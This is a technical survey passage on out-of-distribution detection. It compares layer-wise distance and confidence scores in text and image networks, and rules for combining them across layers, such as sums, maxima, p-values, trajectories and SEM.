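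Suppose the assistant was trained on "move money to my savings" but not on "move money from my savings". The intent is new, but the average word embeddings of the two sentences differ only by $(e_{\text{to}}-e_{\text{from}})/5$. Most of the nouns and adjectives in a restaurant review differ from those in a film review, so their averages are much further apart. So far, text behaves like images, with the first layer responding more to appearance than to class.

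The comparison doesn't hold for the mortgage question, which is also a new intent but brings its own vocabulary and so moves the average as a new topic would. Blur or contrast rarely determines what object a photograph shows, whereas the words that set a text's topic or style often determine its class too. The same word can even express opposite opinions, since "cold" is a complaint about soup and praise for beer. Whether topic is irrelevant variation also depends on the task, because it is the label when a classifier sorts news but a nuisance when it sorts opinions.

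How the activations are pooled also matters more for text than for images. Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa, which turn a text into vectors for a classifier, place a marker token at the start, and the classifier usually receives only that token's activations. Before the first attention layer, the marker's vector is identical for every text, so a distance measured there is zero. Later layers copy information from the other tokens into the marker's vector. A single position can therefore gain information with depth, even though the data-processing inequality still holds for all the tokens together.

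### Density and confidence on the two shifts

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divide a text's features into background features $\phi_b$, which are independent of the label, and semantic features $\phi_s$, which are not. If the two groups are also independent of each other, then

$$p(y\mid x) \propto p(\phi_b\mid y)\,p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y) \propto p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)$$

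The background term cancels because it is the same for every label, so an ideal classifier's confidence cannot reveal a background shift. The probability density of the text, however, falls when either group becomes unusual. Long and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion for linear image classifiers. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is a simplification, and "cold" violates it.

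They tested the prediction on 14 pairs of English datasets. For confidence, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the training classes, which means that they continued training a pretrained model on labelled examples, and then used MSP. For density, they fine-tuned GPT-2, a small generative model, to predict the next token of the training texts, and used its perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

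If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Perplexity is higher when the model gives the tokens lower probabilities. The table shows selected AUROCs. SST-2 and IMDB contain film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of restaurants and other businesses. In MNLI and RTE, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

| Training texts | OOD texts | Perplexity | MSP | Classifier's change in accuracy |
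|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Yelp | 98.7% | 57.5% | +0.6 points |
| IMDB | Yelp | 77.9% | 67.1% | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | 98.9% | 85.9% | −9.3 |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | −8.3 |
| Five classes of news | 36 other classes of news | 60.2% | 78.9% | not applicable |
| Four classes of Wikipedia entries | Ten other classes | 75.4% | 88.8% | not applicable |

Perplexity detected 11 of the 12 background shifts better than MSP, the exception being the shift between MNLI and RTE, while MSP was better at detecting both semantic shifts. MSP also responded to some background shifts, mostly those that lowered the classifier's accuracy. The first row closely matches the film-review example. The classifier was slightly more accurate on Yelp reviews than on the film reviews it was trained to classify, yet perplexity ranked nearly every Yelp review as more unusual than a film review.

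Arora and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on word counts, using labelled examples from both datasets in each pair. It separated every pair of review datasets with an AUROC of at least 99.8%, so vocabulary alone is enough to detect these background shifts. It did nearly as well on the new Wikipedia classes (99.6%) but reached only 72% on the new news classes. A semantic shift can therefore change the vocabulary about as much as a background shift does, or far less.

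Perplexity fails on repetitive text because repetition is easy for a generative model to predict. Appending "and true is true" five times to every MNLI premise lowered its AUROC to 20%. The density in CovariateFlow had the same weakness with washed-out images.

### What fine-tuning does to the last layer

Perplexity and MSP came from two different networks, so the comparison is weak evidence about what one network's activations contain. *Fine-Tuning Deteriorates General Textual Out-of-Distribution Detection by Distorting Task-Agnostic Features* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) measured distances at the last layer of RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning. It used four background shifts, each between datasets of film reviews or between datasets of toxic comments, and four semantic shifts, each made by holding out some classes of news or intents.

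| Score | Background shift: AUROC | Background shift: FPR95 | New classes: AUROC | New classes: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, fine-tuned | 65% | 89% | 78% | 57% |
| Mahalanobis, fine-tuned | 72% | 81% | 89% | 34% |
| Mahalanobis, pretrained only | 93% | 30% | 74% | 71% |
| Nearest neighbours, fine-tuned | 73% | 81% | 89% | 33% |
| Nearest neighbours, pretrained only | 93% | 29% | 79% | 64% |

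Every row that uses a distance takes it from the same layer, and fine-tuning alone reverses which shift is easier to detect, so depth cannot explain the difference. Training on labels strengthened the response to new classes and weakened the response to the background, which fits the argument from invariance better than most image results do.

Some of the background shifts were very easy to detect. With SST-2 as the training data and IMDB as the OOD data, the pretrained Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 0.01%, but IMDB reviews average 230 tokens and SST-2 reviews 19, so length alone would almost be enough to tell them apart. The distance did much worse with Wikipedia comments as the training data and tweets as the OOD data, where its FPR95 was 74%.

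Chen and colleagues saved RoBERTa at intervals during fine-tuning on SST-2 and trained probes to recover a sentence's length and whether its word order had been changed. As accuracy on SST-2's film reviews rose, both probes became less accurate and detection of IMDB reviews as out-of-distribution got worse. To test whether the lost features were the cause, they tried to preserve them by training the final classifier first and then the whole network. With this method, the FPR95 of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 81% to 60% on background shifts but rose from 34% to 42% on new classes.

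The paper's detector, GNOME, standardises the distances from the pretrained and fine-tuned networks and averages them. Its FPR95 was 37% on background shifts and 36% on new classes, slightly worse than the better network on each, but it did not fail badly on either.

One of Chen and colleagues' smaller experiments varied depth. They averaged the pretrained activations over all tokens, first in the last layer alone and then in the first and last layers together. Adding the first layer lowered FPR95 from 56% to 48% on new classes but left it at 36% on background shifts, where it should have helped if early layers mainly register the background. The vocabulary of the new classes may explain this difference, though they did not test this.

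*Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) also found that distances in pretrained models detected changes of domain almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of 0% in many cases.

### A score at every encoder layer

Darrin and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, covered every layer. They fine-tuned six encoders of the BERT family on tasks with 2 to 150 classes, in English, French, German and Spanish, and tested them on about 180 pairs of datasets. At each layer they computed one of three anomaly scores:

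- the Mahalanobis distance to each class, with a separate covariance for each
- the cosine similarity to the closest training text, with its sign reversed
- a depth score, which projects the training points onto random directions and checks how close to the edge of the cloud the new text lies

For encoders fine-tuned on SST-2, the best layer varied with the OOD dataset and the score, and it was rarely the last. To avoid choosing a layer, Darrin and colleagues collect the scores from all layers into one vector, as Guglielmo and Masana did with energies, and use an ordinary anomaly detector to compare it with the vectors of the training texts. This method needs no OOD examples. For scores computed per class, they run the detector for each class and keep the lowest result.

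One of the detectors used for this step is an isolation forest, which splits the data at random values and counts how many splits it takes to separate a point from the rest, with unusual points needing fewer splits. The table compares the last layer with the layer an oracle would pick and with the best way of combining the layers.

| Score at each layer | AUROC, last layer | AUROC, best layer (oracle) | AUROC, best combination |
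|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | 92% | 95% | 94% |
| Cosine similarity | 92% | 97% | 99% |
| Depth score | 66% | 90% | 89% |

Combining scores from several layers can beat the oracle because the relationship between the scores is also informative. Suppose ordinary texts score anywhere from 0 to 10 at layers 4 and 12, but the two scores rarely differ by more than 1. A text that scores 2 at layer 4 and 8 at layer 12 is then very unusual, even though each score is ordinary for its layer.

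Combining layers with an isolation forest improved the Mahalanobis distance's result by only 2 points over the last layer alone. The four other detectors tried in place of the isolation forest all did worse than the last layer alone, scoring 81% to 91%. How the layers are combined therefore matters about as much as which layer is chosen.

In one BERT model fine-tuned to recognise emotions, the isolation forest relied on different layers for two OOD datasets, one of news postings and one of sentence pairs. Both datasets differ from the training texts in topic, style and task at once. The same is true of most of the 180 dataset pairs, so the variation in the best layer can't be attributed to either covariate or semantic shift. Darrin and colleagues left out changes of language because every method detected them easily. They also tested a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR, where the last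 layer was usually the best.

### Depth in large generative models

The early-versus-late pattern carries over poorly to generative models, partly because their last layer feeds a choice among tokens, rather than among classes as in an image classifier, so specific words matter again at the end. *Layer by Layer* (2025) compared layers on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping texts, and found that intermediate layers consistently did better than the final one. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, associates the first and last layers with language-specific processing and the middle layers with concepts. If that is right, the middle layers are the natural place to look for a new intent.

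Text models also seem to represent more than individual words within their early layers. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) tracked how closely different models' activations agree. Agreement was at first higher for texts with scrambled words, but became higher for paraphrased texts within the early layers. Neither this result nor the two before it measures distance from training data.

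Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, come closer to detection. They passed texts through Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and used sparse autoencoders to list each layer's ten strongest features. They scored each pair of texts by dividing the number of shared features by the number in either list, so two lists with five features in common score 5/15, or 33%. Texts from the same domain scored highest in the middle layers. This result alone doesn't show that the middle layers are best for detection, since texts from other domains might share the same features.

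They then recorded which features occurred in the training domain and scored each new text by how many of its features were on record. Features recorded layer by layer gave an average AUROC of 84% over 12 pairs of datasets, and pairs of features from adjacent layers gave 92%. As with the encoders, the path through the layers was more informative than single layers. New classes within a dataset were much harder to detect than a change of dataset. The smaller Gemma model did especially badly on a set of 150 intents, which Shaheen and Mendelson attribute to many intents activating overlapping features.

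The same difficulty appears in Llama 2 (2023), which *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested without fine-tuning. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC above 99.9% when the OOD texts came from an unrelated task, but only 67% on Banking77, a set of bank customers' requests with 38 familiar intents and 39 new ones. A linear classifier trained with examples of out-of-scope requests reached 96% at its best layer. The choice of layer explains little of this gain, because a simpler score that used only the direction between the two group means reached just 70% at its own best layer. As with the unseen diseases in chest X-rays, the activations contained the information, but the distance gave it too little weight.

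Evidence on prose style is limited, but *Atomic Literary Styling* (2025) reports that the neurons that distinguish styles of prose lie mainly in the late layers of a language model. The strongest neuron, in layer 18, separated the paper's two styles by 1.4 standard deviations, equivalent to an AUROC of about 84% if its activations were Gaussian. However, the published distribution covers only layers 16 to 23, so readers can't check the claim that earlier layers barely respond. A late response would make sense, since prose style depends partly on how words are arranged over a sentence, and the first layer represents each token separately.

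## Combining the scores of many layers into one detector

No single layer responds best to every kind of unusual input, so many detectors compute a score at each layer and combine the scores into one number. The choice of combination rule matters because each rule is based on an assumption about how an anomaly affects the layers.

### Putting the layers on one scale

Layer scores need standardising before they are added, as in the multi-branch detector for chest X-rays, or the layer with the largest spread will dominate the sum. Because the scores have different scales, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, first subtract each score's mean on ID data and divide by its standard deviation.

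As with thresholds, it is best to estimate each layer's mean and standard deviation on held-out images. Suppose a layer's squared distances are 512 ± 32 on the training images but 700 ± 60 on new images of the same kind. An ordinary new image at 700 should get a standardised score of 0, but using the training figures would give it 5.9. The gap between training and new images can also differ between layers, so standardising on training images can exaggerate some layers' scores relative to others.

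One detector cannot work at all without held-out images. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, describe each image by the Gram matrices of its activations, the same statistics that style transfer uses. They compute ten versions at each layer by raising the activations *F* to a power *p* from 1 to 10:

$$G^p = \left(F^p\,(F^p)^\top\right)^{1/p}$$

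The powers and the root apply to each entry separately. Higher powers emphasise the strongest responses. If a channel responds with 1, 1, 1 and 3 at four positions, its diagonal entry is 1 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 12 for *p* = 1, but almost exactly 9 for *p* = 10, because the strongest response contributes nearly all of the sum.

For each entry, Sastry and Oore record the lowest and highest values among training images that the network assigned to the same class. A new value inside this range has a deviation of 0. Outside it, the deviation is the relative distance to the nearer limit, so with a range of 2 to 10, a value of 12 deviates by 0.2 and a value of 1 by 0.5. The deviations at layer *l* add up to $\delta_l$, and the anomaly score is

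$$\Delta = \sum_l \frac{\delta_l}{\mathbb{E}[\delta_l]}$$

where $\mathbb{E}[\delta_l]$ is the average deviation on held-out ID images. Every training image lies inside the range that it helped to set, so on training images this average would be zero.

The table compares this score with a raw sum of the deviations, using results converted to FPR95. The average covers 24 combinations of network, training data and OOD data, and excludes tests of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100. The other rows are for a ResNet-34.

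| Training data and OOD data | Raw sum | Each layer divided by its average |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 24 combinations | 10% | 4% |
| CIFAR-100 and pictures of scenes | 38% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 58% | 67% |

Rescaling helped greatly on the scenes but hurt on the similar classes of CIFAR-100, possibly because the raw sum gives more weight to layers with many channels, which come late in a ResNet. When Sastry and Oore used one block at a time, early blocks detected the OOD images better than late blocks in every combination, although the images showed new classes. They had shrunk the scenes and several other sets of photographs to 32 by 32 pixels, which may also have changed the fine detail.

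Dividing each layer's deviation by its average can still leave the layers with different spreads. If two layers both have an average deviation of 10 but have standard deviations of 1 and 10, the rescaled values have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and the second layer still dominates the sum.

### Sums, maxima and correlations

Suppose the hospital's detector uses two standardised scores, one from an early layer and one from a late layer. In this idealised case, an X-ray from the new scanner scores (4, 0) and one with an unseen disease scores (0, 4). A third X-ray, from the old scanner and with a familiar diagnosis, is somewhat unusual at both layers and scores (2.5, 2.5).

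The simplest rules take the sum or the maximum. A third option is to treat the scores as a new vector *s* and compute its squared Mahalanobis distance from the average ordinary image. If the two scores have correlation ρ on ordinary images, this is

$$D^2 = \frac{s_1^2 - 2\rho s_1 s_2 + s_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

| X-ray | Scores | Sum | Maximum | $D^2$, ρ = 0 | $D^2$, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
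| New scanner | (4, 0) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 84.2 |
| Unseen disease | (0, 4) | 4 | 4 | 16 | 84.2 |
| Slightly unusual | (2.5, 2.5) | 5 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 6.6 |

Every rule gives the new scanner and the unseen disease the same value, so a radiologist can't tell from the combined score which of them caused an alarm.

The rules rank the third X-ray differently because it has the highest sum but the lowest maximum. The Mahalanobis distance depends heavily on the correlation. With ρ = 0.9, an ordinary X-ray with an early score of 4 would have a late score of about 3.6, give or take 0.4, so a late score of 0 is extremely unusual. Two scores of 2.5 are consistent with this correlation, and if ordinary scores follow a Gaussian distribution, about 4% of ordinary X-rays would have a larger distance.

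Unlike the sum and the maximum, this rule also responds to unusually low scores, since (−2.5, −2.5) has the same distance as (2.5, 2.5). That could help with inputs that lie unusually close to the average, such as the healthy brains in the tumour study by Lambert and colleagues. But the rule needs an accurate estimate of the correlation. If ρ were 0.8 instead of 0.9, the squared distance of (4, 0) would be 44 instead of 84.

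The choice between summing the layers' scores and taking their maximum depends on how many layers an anomaly affects. Suppose ten layers have independent scores, each standard Gaussian on ordinary images, and the threshold accepts 95% of those images. Some anomalies raise one layer's score by 4, and others raise every layer's score by 1.

| Change in the scores | Caught by the sum | Caught by the maximum |
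|---|---|---|
| One layer rises by 4 | 35% | 93% |
| All ten layers rise by 1 | 94% | 45% |

In the first row, random variation in the other nine layers obscures the change in the sum. In the second row, no single score is high enough to exceed the threshold reliably. Choi and colleagues used the maximum, setting negative values to zero. Their layer scores come from a generative model and estimate how much an image would change the layer's weights if it were added to the training set. The multi-branch detector for chest X-rays also resembles taking the maximum, because any one of its four scores can flag an image.

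### Weights fitted to known anomalies

An engineer who already has examples of anomalies can let the data determine how much each layer counts. In 2018, Lee and colleagues used a weighted sum of the distances,

$$\text{score} = \sum_l \alpha_l\,D_l^2$$

and chose the weights $\alpha_l$ by logistic regression, which finds the linear combination that best predicts whether an input is OOD. They expected uninformative layers to receive weights near zero. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, combining the layers reduced FPR95 from 45% to 9% without altering the test image's pixels. Altering the pixels as well reduced it to 4%.

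These weights came from validation images of house numbers, the same kind of anomaly as in the test. Lee and colleagues also tried tuning their detector on adversarial images instead, which are familiar images with small changes designed to fool the classifier. The table gives FPR95 for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

| OOD data | Tuned on the same kind of OOD data | Tuned on adversarial images |
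|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 8% | 58% |
| Objects from ImageNet | 9% | 30% |
| Scenes | 9% | 43% |

On scenes, the loss was small for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, whose FPR95 rose from 1% to 2%. Lee and colleagues also retuned how strongly they altered the pixels, so the weights may not explain all of the difference.

The two-layer example shows how fitted weights can fail. If ordinary and anomalous scores are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, logistic regression with enough data finds weights proportional to

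$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_{\text{OOD}}-\mu_{\text{ID}})$$

Suppose the only anomalies available for fitting come from the new scanner, with an average score of (4, 0). If the layers are uncorrelated, the weights are proportional to (1, 0). The late layer gets no weight, so an unseen disease at (0, 4) gets the same score as the average ordinary X-ray.

With a correlation of 0.9, the weights are proportional to (1, −0.9). The late layer now has a negative weight because subtracting its score removes variation that the two layers share. The new scanner scores 4, about nine standard deviations above the ordinary average. The unseen disease scores −3.6, about eight standard deviations below it, so the detector ranks the disease as more normal than almost every ordinary X-ray. Collecting more images from the new scanner would make the estimate of these weights more precise but would not correct this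 ranking.

Anthony and Kamnitsas saw a milder version of this problem when weights fitted to one pasted shape made another shape harder to detect. Adding the scores with equal weights would avoid the reversal, since both inputs would score 4, but a score of 4 is only about two standard deviations above average when the correlation is 0.9. Fitted weights can therefore be useful when future anomalies resemble the known ones.

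### Combining p-values

A p-value puts any score on a common scale from 0 to 1. It is the probability that an ordinary input would have a score at least as extreme as the one observed. If ordinary scores have a continuous distribution, their p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 at every layer.

In *A statistical framework for efficient out of distribution detection*, Haroush, Frostig and colleagues (2021) build a detector from p-values in three steps. First, they pool each channel to one number and convert it to a p-value by comparing it with the values from training images of the same class. Next, they combine the channels' p-values within each layer and convert the result to a single p-value, so that layers with many channels don't dominate. Finally, they combine the layers' p-values and compare the result with those from held-out images.

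To combine *m* p-values $q_1,\ldots,q_m$, they consider two classical statistics:

$$\text{Fisher} = -2\sum_{i=1}^m \log q_i, \qquad \text{Simes} = \min_i \frac{m}{i}\,q_{(i)}$$

where $q_{(i)}$ is the *i*-th smallest p-value. Fisher's statistic adds up evidence from all layers, whereas Simes' can be decided by a single very small p-value. If the layers are independent, Fisher's statistic has a known distribution, which turns it into a combined p-value.

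*p-DkNN* (2022) recommends a third rule, averaging the p-values, for strongly dependent tests such as those on layers of one network. The rule multiplies the average by 2 to control false alarms.

| p-values at four layers | Fisher, assuming independence | Simes | Twice the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.046 | 0.004 | 1 (capped) |
| 0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

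If the four layers in the second row are copies of one another, they contain no more evidence than one layer, so the combined p-value should be 0.05. Fisher's 0.002 is far too small, while twice the average is 0.10, which is conservative. But in the first row, using twice the average hides the response of one layer because the three ordinary p-values keep the average high.

Haroush and colleagues avoid assuming that layers are independent by comparing the combined statistic with its values on held-out images, which have the same dependence between layers. This controls the false alarm rate whichever combining rule they use. The guarantee requires images that the network did not train on, but their main benchmark results use only training images to allow comparison with earlier work. They report that using a held-out set did not meaningfully change detection.

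The guarantee on the false alarm rate also depends on which classes the image is compared with. The detector can test an image against every class and flag it only if all the p-values are low. Testing only the predicted class needs less computation, but a familiar image that the network misclassifies may then look anomalous. With a nominal false alarm rate of 5% and a classifier that is right 90% of the time, the bound on the false alarm rate becomes 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.1 = 14.5%, which assumes that every misclassified image is flagged.

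Haroush and colleagues use Simes across channels and Fisher across layers in their final detector. This combination suits an anomaly that affects a few channels in each of many layers. They report that combining layers improved detection by 50% on average over single-layer versions. They warn that uninformative layers make detection harder. For example, adding four such layers to the first row of the table would double its Simes value from 0.004 to 0.008.

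*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) uses conformal p-values, which come from ranking a score among *n* held-out scores:

$$q = \frac{1+\#\{\text{held-out scores} \ge s\}}{n+1}$$

With *n* held-out images, the smallest possible p-value for a layer is 1/(*n* + 1). If only one layer out of ten responds, its p-value must be at most 0.005 for the Simes value to be 0.05 or lower, which requires at least 199 held-out images.

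The paper's detector adapts the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which compares the *i*-th smallest of *m* p-values with the threshold α*i*/*m*, where α is the chosen error rate. Flagging an input when at least one p-value is at or below its threshold is equivalent to flagging it when its Simes value is at most α. According to the paper, an existing guarantee for this procedure with conformal p-values applies only when the underlying test statistics are independent, and those from different layers rarely are.

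The p-values of different images can also depend on each other. If the hospital ranks all of today's X-rays against the same held-out set, a chance peculiarity of that set affects all of their p-values. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that this dependence makes Fisher's test invalid for combining evidence across images, and proposes adjusted p-values that avoid the problem.

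### Trajectories through the network

Another approach treats the scores at successive layers as a curve, or trajectory. Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, measure how far an image's activations $z_l$ extend in the direction of each class mean $\mu_{l,c}$, and weight the result by the classifier's probability $p_c$ for that class:

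$$d_l = \sum_c p_c\,\lVert z_l\rVert\cos\angle(z_l,\mu_{l,c})$$

They divide each $d_l$ by its largest value on the training images, which gives a rescaled trajectory *u*. The average over training images, $\bar u$, is the reference. With the sign reversed so that high values mean unusual, the anomaly score is

$$-\sum_l u_l\,\bar u_l$$

Despite its name, this rule does not use the order of the layers, since swapping two layers in both *u* and $\bar u$ leaves the sum unchanged. It can also miss a trajectory with an unusual shape. If $\bar u$ is (0.5, 0.5), the trajectories (0.5, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.1) get the same score. Dadalto and colleagues acknowledge that the method is equivalent to a linear model, so it is effectively a weighted sum with weights taken from ID data. It works best if OOD inputs produce smaller projections than ID inputs.

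Rescaling by the maximum also makes the weights sensitive to extreme training images. If a layer's projections average 8 with a maximum of 10, its average contribution is about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Adding one training image with a projection of 100 would reduce that to about 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064.

They compared this rule with others on a DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier with many connections between layers. Every row in the table uses the same projections, and the average also covers two more scene datasets.

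| Rule | iNaturalist, AUROC | Textures, AUROC | Average AUROC over four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer only | 95% | 91% | 91% |
| Euclidean distance between trajectories | 89% | 96% | 87% |
| Mahalanobis distance between trajectories | 83% | 94% | 80% |
| Isolation forest | 88% | 95% | 86% |
| Trajectory projection | 93% | 98% | 92% |

Every combination improved detection of textures but worsened detection of wildlife, so judging them by the average alone would be misleading. Adding earlier layers seems to help mainly when the OOD images have unusual local patterns.

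Dadalto and colleagues suggest that the standard rules fail because they don't account for the sequential dependence between layers. That doesn't fully explain the Mahalanobis result, since the covariance includes the correlations between layers. A likelier explanation is that if an OOD image's projections fall together at many layers, the change follows the usual correlation, so the Mahalanobis distance gives it little weight, as with (2.5, 2.5). A weighted sum adds up the changes across layers.

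The results also depend on the network. On a ResNet-50, trajectory projection had an average AUROC of 95%, compared with 93% for ReAct, the best competing method. On a vision transformer, it reached 87%, slightly below the 88% of a Mahalanobis distance at the penultimate layer. Using Mahalanobis distances along the trajectory raised the transformer's average to 89%, but detection improved only on textures, from 88% to 95%, and got slightly worse on the other three datasets. Ag-EBO's Mahalanobis version was similarly strong on textures, whereas in the text experiments of Darrin and colleagues, an isolation forest over the layers improved average detection.

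### Choosing which layers of CLIP to average

Using fewer layers can reduce the noise from uninformative ones. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) chooses a small set of layers without any OOD examples. Its main experiments use CLIP ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies an image by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a dog". At layer *l*, the paper converts the activations $z_l$ to a vector $I_l(x)$ with CLIP's own final projection and compares it with the text vector $T_c$ of each class:

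$$S_l(x) = \max_c \frac{e^{\cos(I_l(x),\,T_c)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(I_l(x),\,T_k)/\tau}}$$

This is a softmax probability whose temperature τ controls how sharply it favours the best match. A high value suggests a familiar image, so $-S_l$ is an anomaly score. The method is therefore related to MSP rather than to a distance from training images.

Single early layers were weak detectors. Across seven kinds of pretrained model, the final layer was usually the best, and the few improvements from using an earlier layer were small or specific to one network. Early layers may have done poorly both because they lack information and because the final projection was trained on the final layer's activations rather than theirs.

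Averaging several layers worked better. For a set of layers *C*, the combined score is

$$S_C(x) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{l\in C} S_l(x)$$

Every set includes the final layer and has at most five layers. With 12 layers available, there are 562 such sets. To choose among them, the method computes $S_C$ for unlabelled ID images, sorts the values into a histogram and finds its entropy,

$$H(C) = -\sum_b p_b\log p_b$$

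where $p_b$ is the share of images in bin *b*. It then keeps the set with the lowest entropy. If the scores are spread evenly over four bins, the entropy is 1.39. If 85% fall in one bin and 5% in each of the others, it is 0.59, so the method prefers the second set.

The idea is that if ordinary scores are tightly concentrated, an unusual image's score is more likely to fall outside their range. But low entropy alone doesn't guarantee this, since a score that was the same for every image would have zero entropy and detect nothing. Requiring the final layer guards against that extreme case, though it can't ensure that OOD scores fall outside the ordinary range.

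The table gives FPR95 with ImageNet as the ID data. SUN and Places both contain scenes.

| OOD data | Final layer only | Selected layers |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 30.7% | 16.0% |
| SUN | 37.4% | 45.6% |
| Places | 43.7% | 35.7% |
| Textures | 57.3% | 25.5% |
| Mean | 42.3% | 30.7% |

Textures account for more than two-thirds of the net improvement. Results improved on one scene dataset and worsened on the other, so a set of layers that helps with one collection of scenes can hurt with another. In its discussion of different networks and prompts, the paper reports the largest gains on SUN and Places, but its main results for this network do not show that pattern.

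Near-OOD detection also improved, with AUROC rising from 74% to 81% on NINCO and from 63% to 70% on SSB-hard. The gains varied between versions of CLIP. Mean FPR95 fell from 45.6% to 29.0% for the smaller ViT-B/32, which improved on all four far-OOD datasets, but only from 37.2% to 37.1% for the larger ViT-L/14.

The improvement may come more from averaging the layers' scores than from the entropy rule used to choose the layers. *Mysteries of the Deep* reports that randomly chosen sets of layers performed similarly on average, although their results varied much more. Three to six layers generally worked best, and the best sets were consistent for a given ID dataset but differed between ID datasets.

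Averaging helps most when the layers' random variations differ. If *L* standardised scores all have correlation ρ with one another, their average has variance

$$\frac{1+(L-1)\rho}{L}$$

Suppose an anomaly raises each of five layers' scores by one standard deviation. Their average then rises by 2.2 of its own standard deviations if the scores are uncorrelated, but by only 1.04 if their pairwise correlation is 0.9, barely more than a single layer's score. This fits the paper's finding that averaging changed little for transformers trained on class labels, whose layers differ less from one another than CLIP's do.

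## Using early-layer scores to cancel style or identify the type of shift

A late-layer distance often rises both for a charcoal sketch of a dog and for a photograph of an okapi. Adding an early-layer distance raises the sketch's score further. Subtracting it instead might remove the part of the score due to style and leave the part due to class. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* introduced a detector based on this idea, called SEM, in 2022.

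### Subtracting the style term

SEM divides an image's features *x* into semantic features $x_s$, which depend on the class, and non-semantic features $x_n$, which describe the style. It assumes that the two vary independently, so their probabilities multiply:

$$p(x) = p(x_s)\,p(x_n)$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$\log p(x_s) = \log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$$

A low value of $\log p(x) - \log p(x_n)$ suggests an unseen class. Reversing the sign gives the anomaly score, which is the negative log-likelihood of the late features, $-\log p(x)$, minus that of the style, $-\log p(x_n)$.

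The first term uses the late features because they usually contain both class and style. The second term uses the mean and standard deviation of each first-layer channel, which follow style more closely than class. SEM fits a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of several Gaussians, to each set of features. The late mixture has one Gaussian per class, and the first-layer mixture has three in total. If a layer has more than 50 features, SEM reduces them before fitting to the 50 directions along which images of the same class vary most.

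The network also trains for ten more epochs with an extra objective, which makes the first-layer statistics of training images more probable and those of artificially altered images, such as blends of two photographs, less probable.

### Tests on digits, objects and X-rays

The paper tested SEM in the full-spectrum setting, where restyled images of known classes count as ID. A small network learned to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST. The ID test images were 10,000 more MNIST digits, 9,298 from another collection of handwritten digits, and 26,032 photographs of house numbers. Letters and clothing were near-OOD, and textures, objects and scenes were far-OOD.

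A second network was trained on CIFAR-10, and its restyled ID images were corrupted photographs and pictures from ImageNet. A third was trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source. Its restyled ID images were X-rays from two other sources, and its near-OOD images were CT scans and X-rays of bones. The table gives average AUROCs.

| Training images and OOD group | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | SEM |
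|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, near | 36.1% | 31.6% | 69.8% | 88.5% |
| Digits, far | 54.9% | 54.2% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| CIFAR-10, near | 71.6% | 65.9% | 72.5% | 75.7% |
| CIFAR-10, far | 72.3% | 67.0% | 74.4% | 78.4% |
| Chest X-rays, near | 21.7% | 45.5% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| Chest X-rays, far | 29.7% | 53.2% | 82.4% | 81.7% |

SEM had the highest AUROC in every row but the last. However, a high AUROC did not always give a usable threshold. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, SEM's AUROC on handwritten digits was 76%, but its FPR95 was 99.7%.

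In the digits test, most of SEM's near-OOD advantage over the Mahalanobis distance came from the way it modelled the late features. The late term alone reached an AUROC of 87.3% on near-OOD images, and subtracting the style term added only about one point. On far-OOD images, subtraction raised the AUROC from 60.8% to 69.7%, but the first-layer score alone reached 72.6%.

The additional training also helped, starting from a near-OOD AUROC of 83.0% for SEM. Ten more epochs with the ordinary classification objective raised this to 86.6%, and the style objective added the last two points. The number of Gaussians was chosen using results on the digits benchmark itself, but this is a smaller concern because the other choices gave near-OOD AUROCs between 84% and 86%.

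### What the older test rewarded

The paper also reports the older kind of digits test, in which only ordinary MNIST images count as ID. The first-layer score without subtraction reached an AUROC of 99.8% on near-OOD images and almost 100% on far-OOD images. It beat every other detector, although the means and standard deviations of first-layer channels contain little information about shape.

SEM averaged 93.9% and 94.2%, the lowest of the detectors in both groups. (These averages do not match the paper's results for individual datasets, which average 97.3% and 89.7%. By those figures SEM would be second only to energy among the standard detectors on near-OOD images, but still last on far-OOD ones.)

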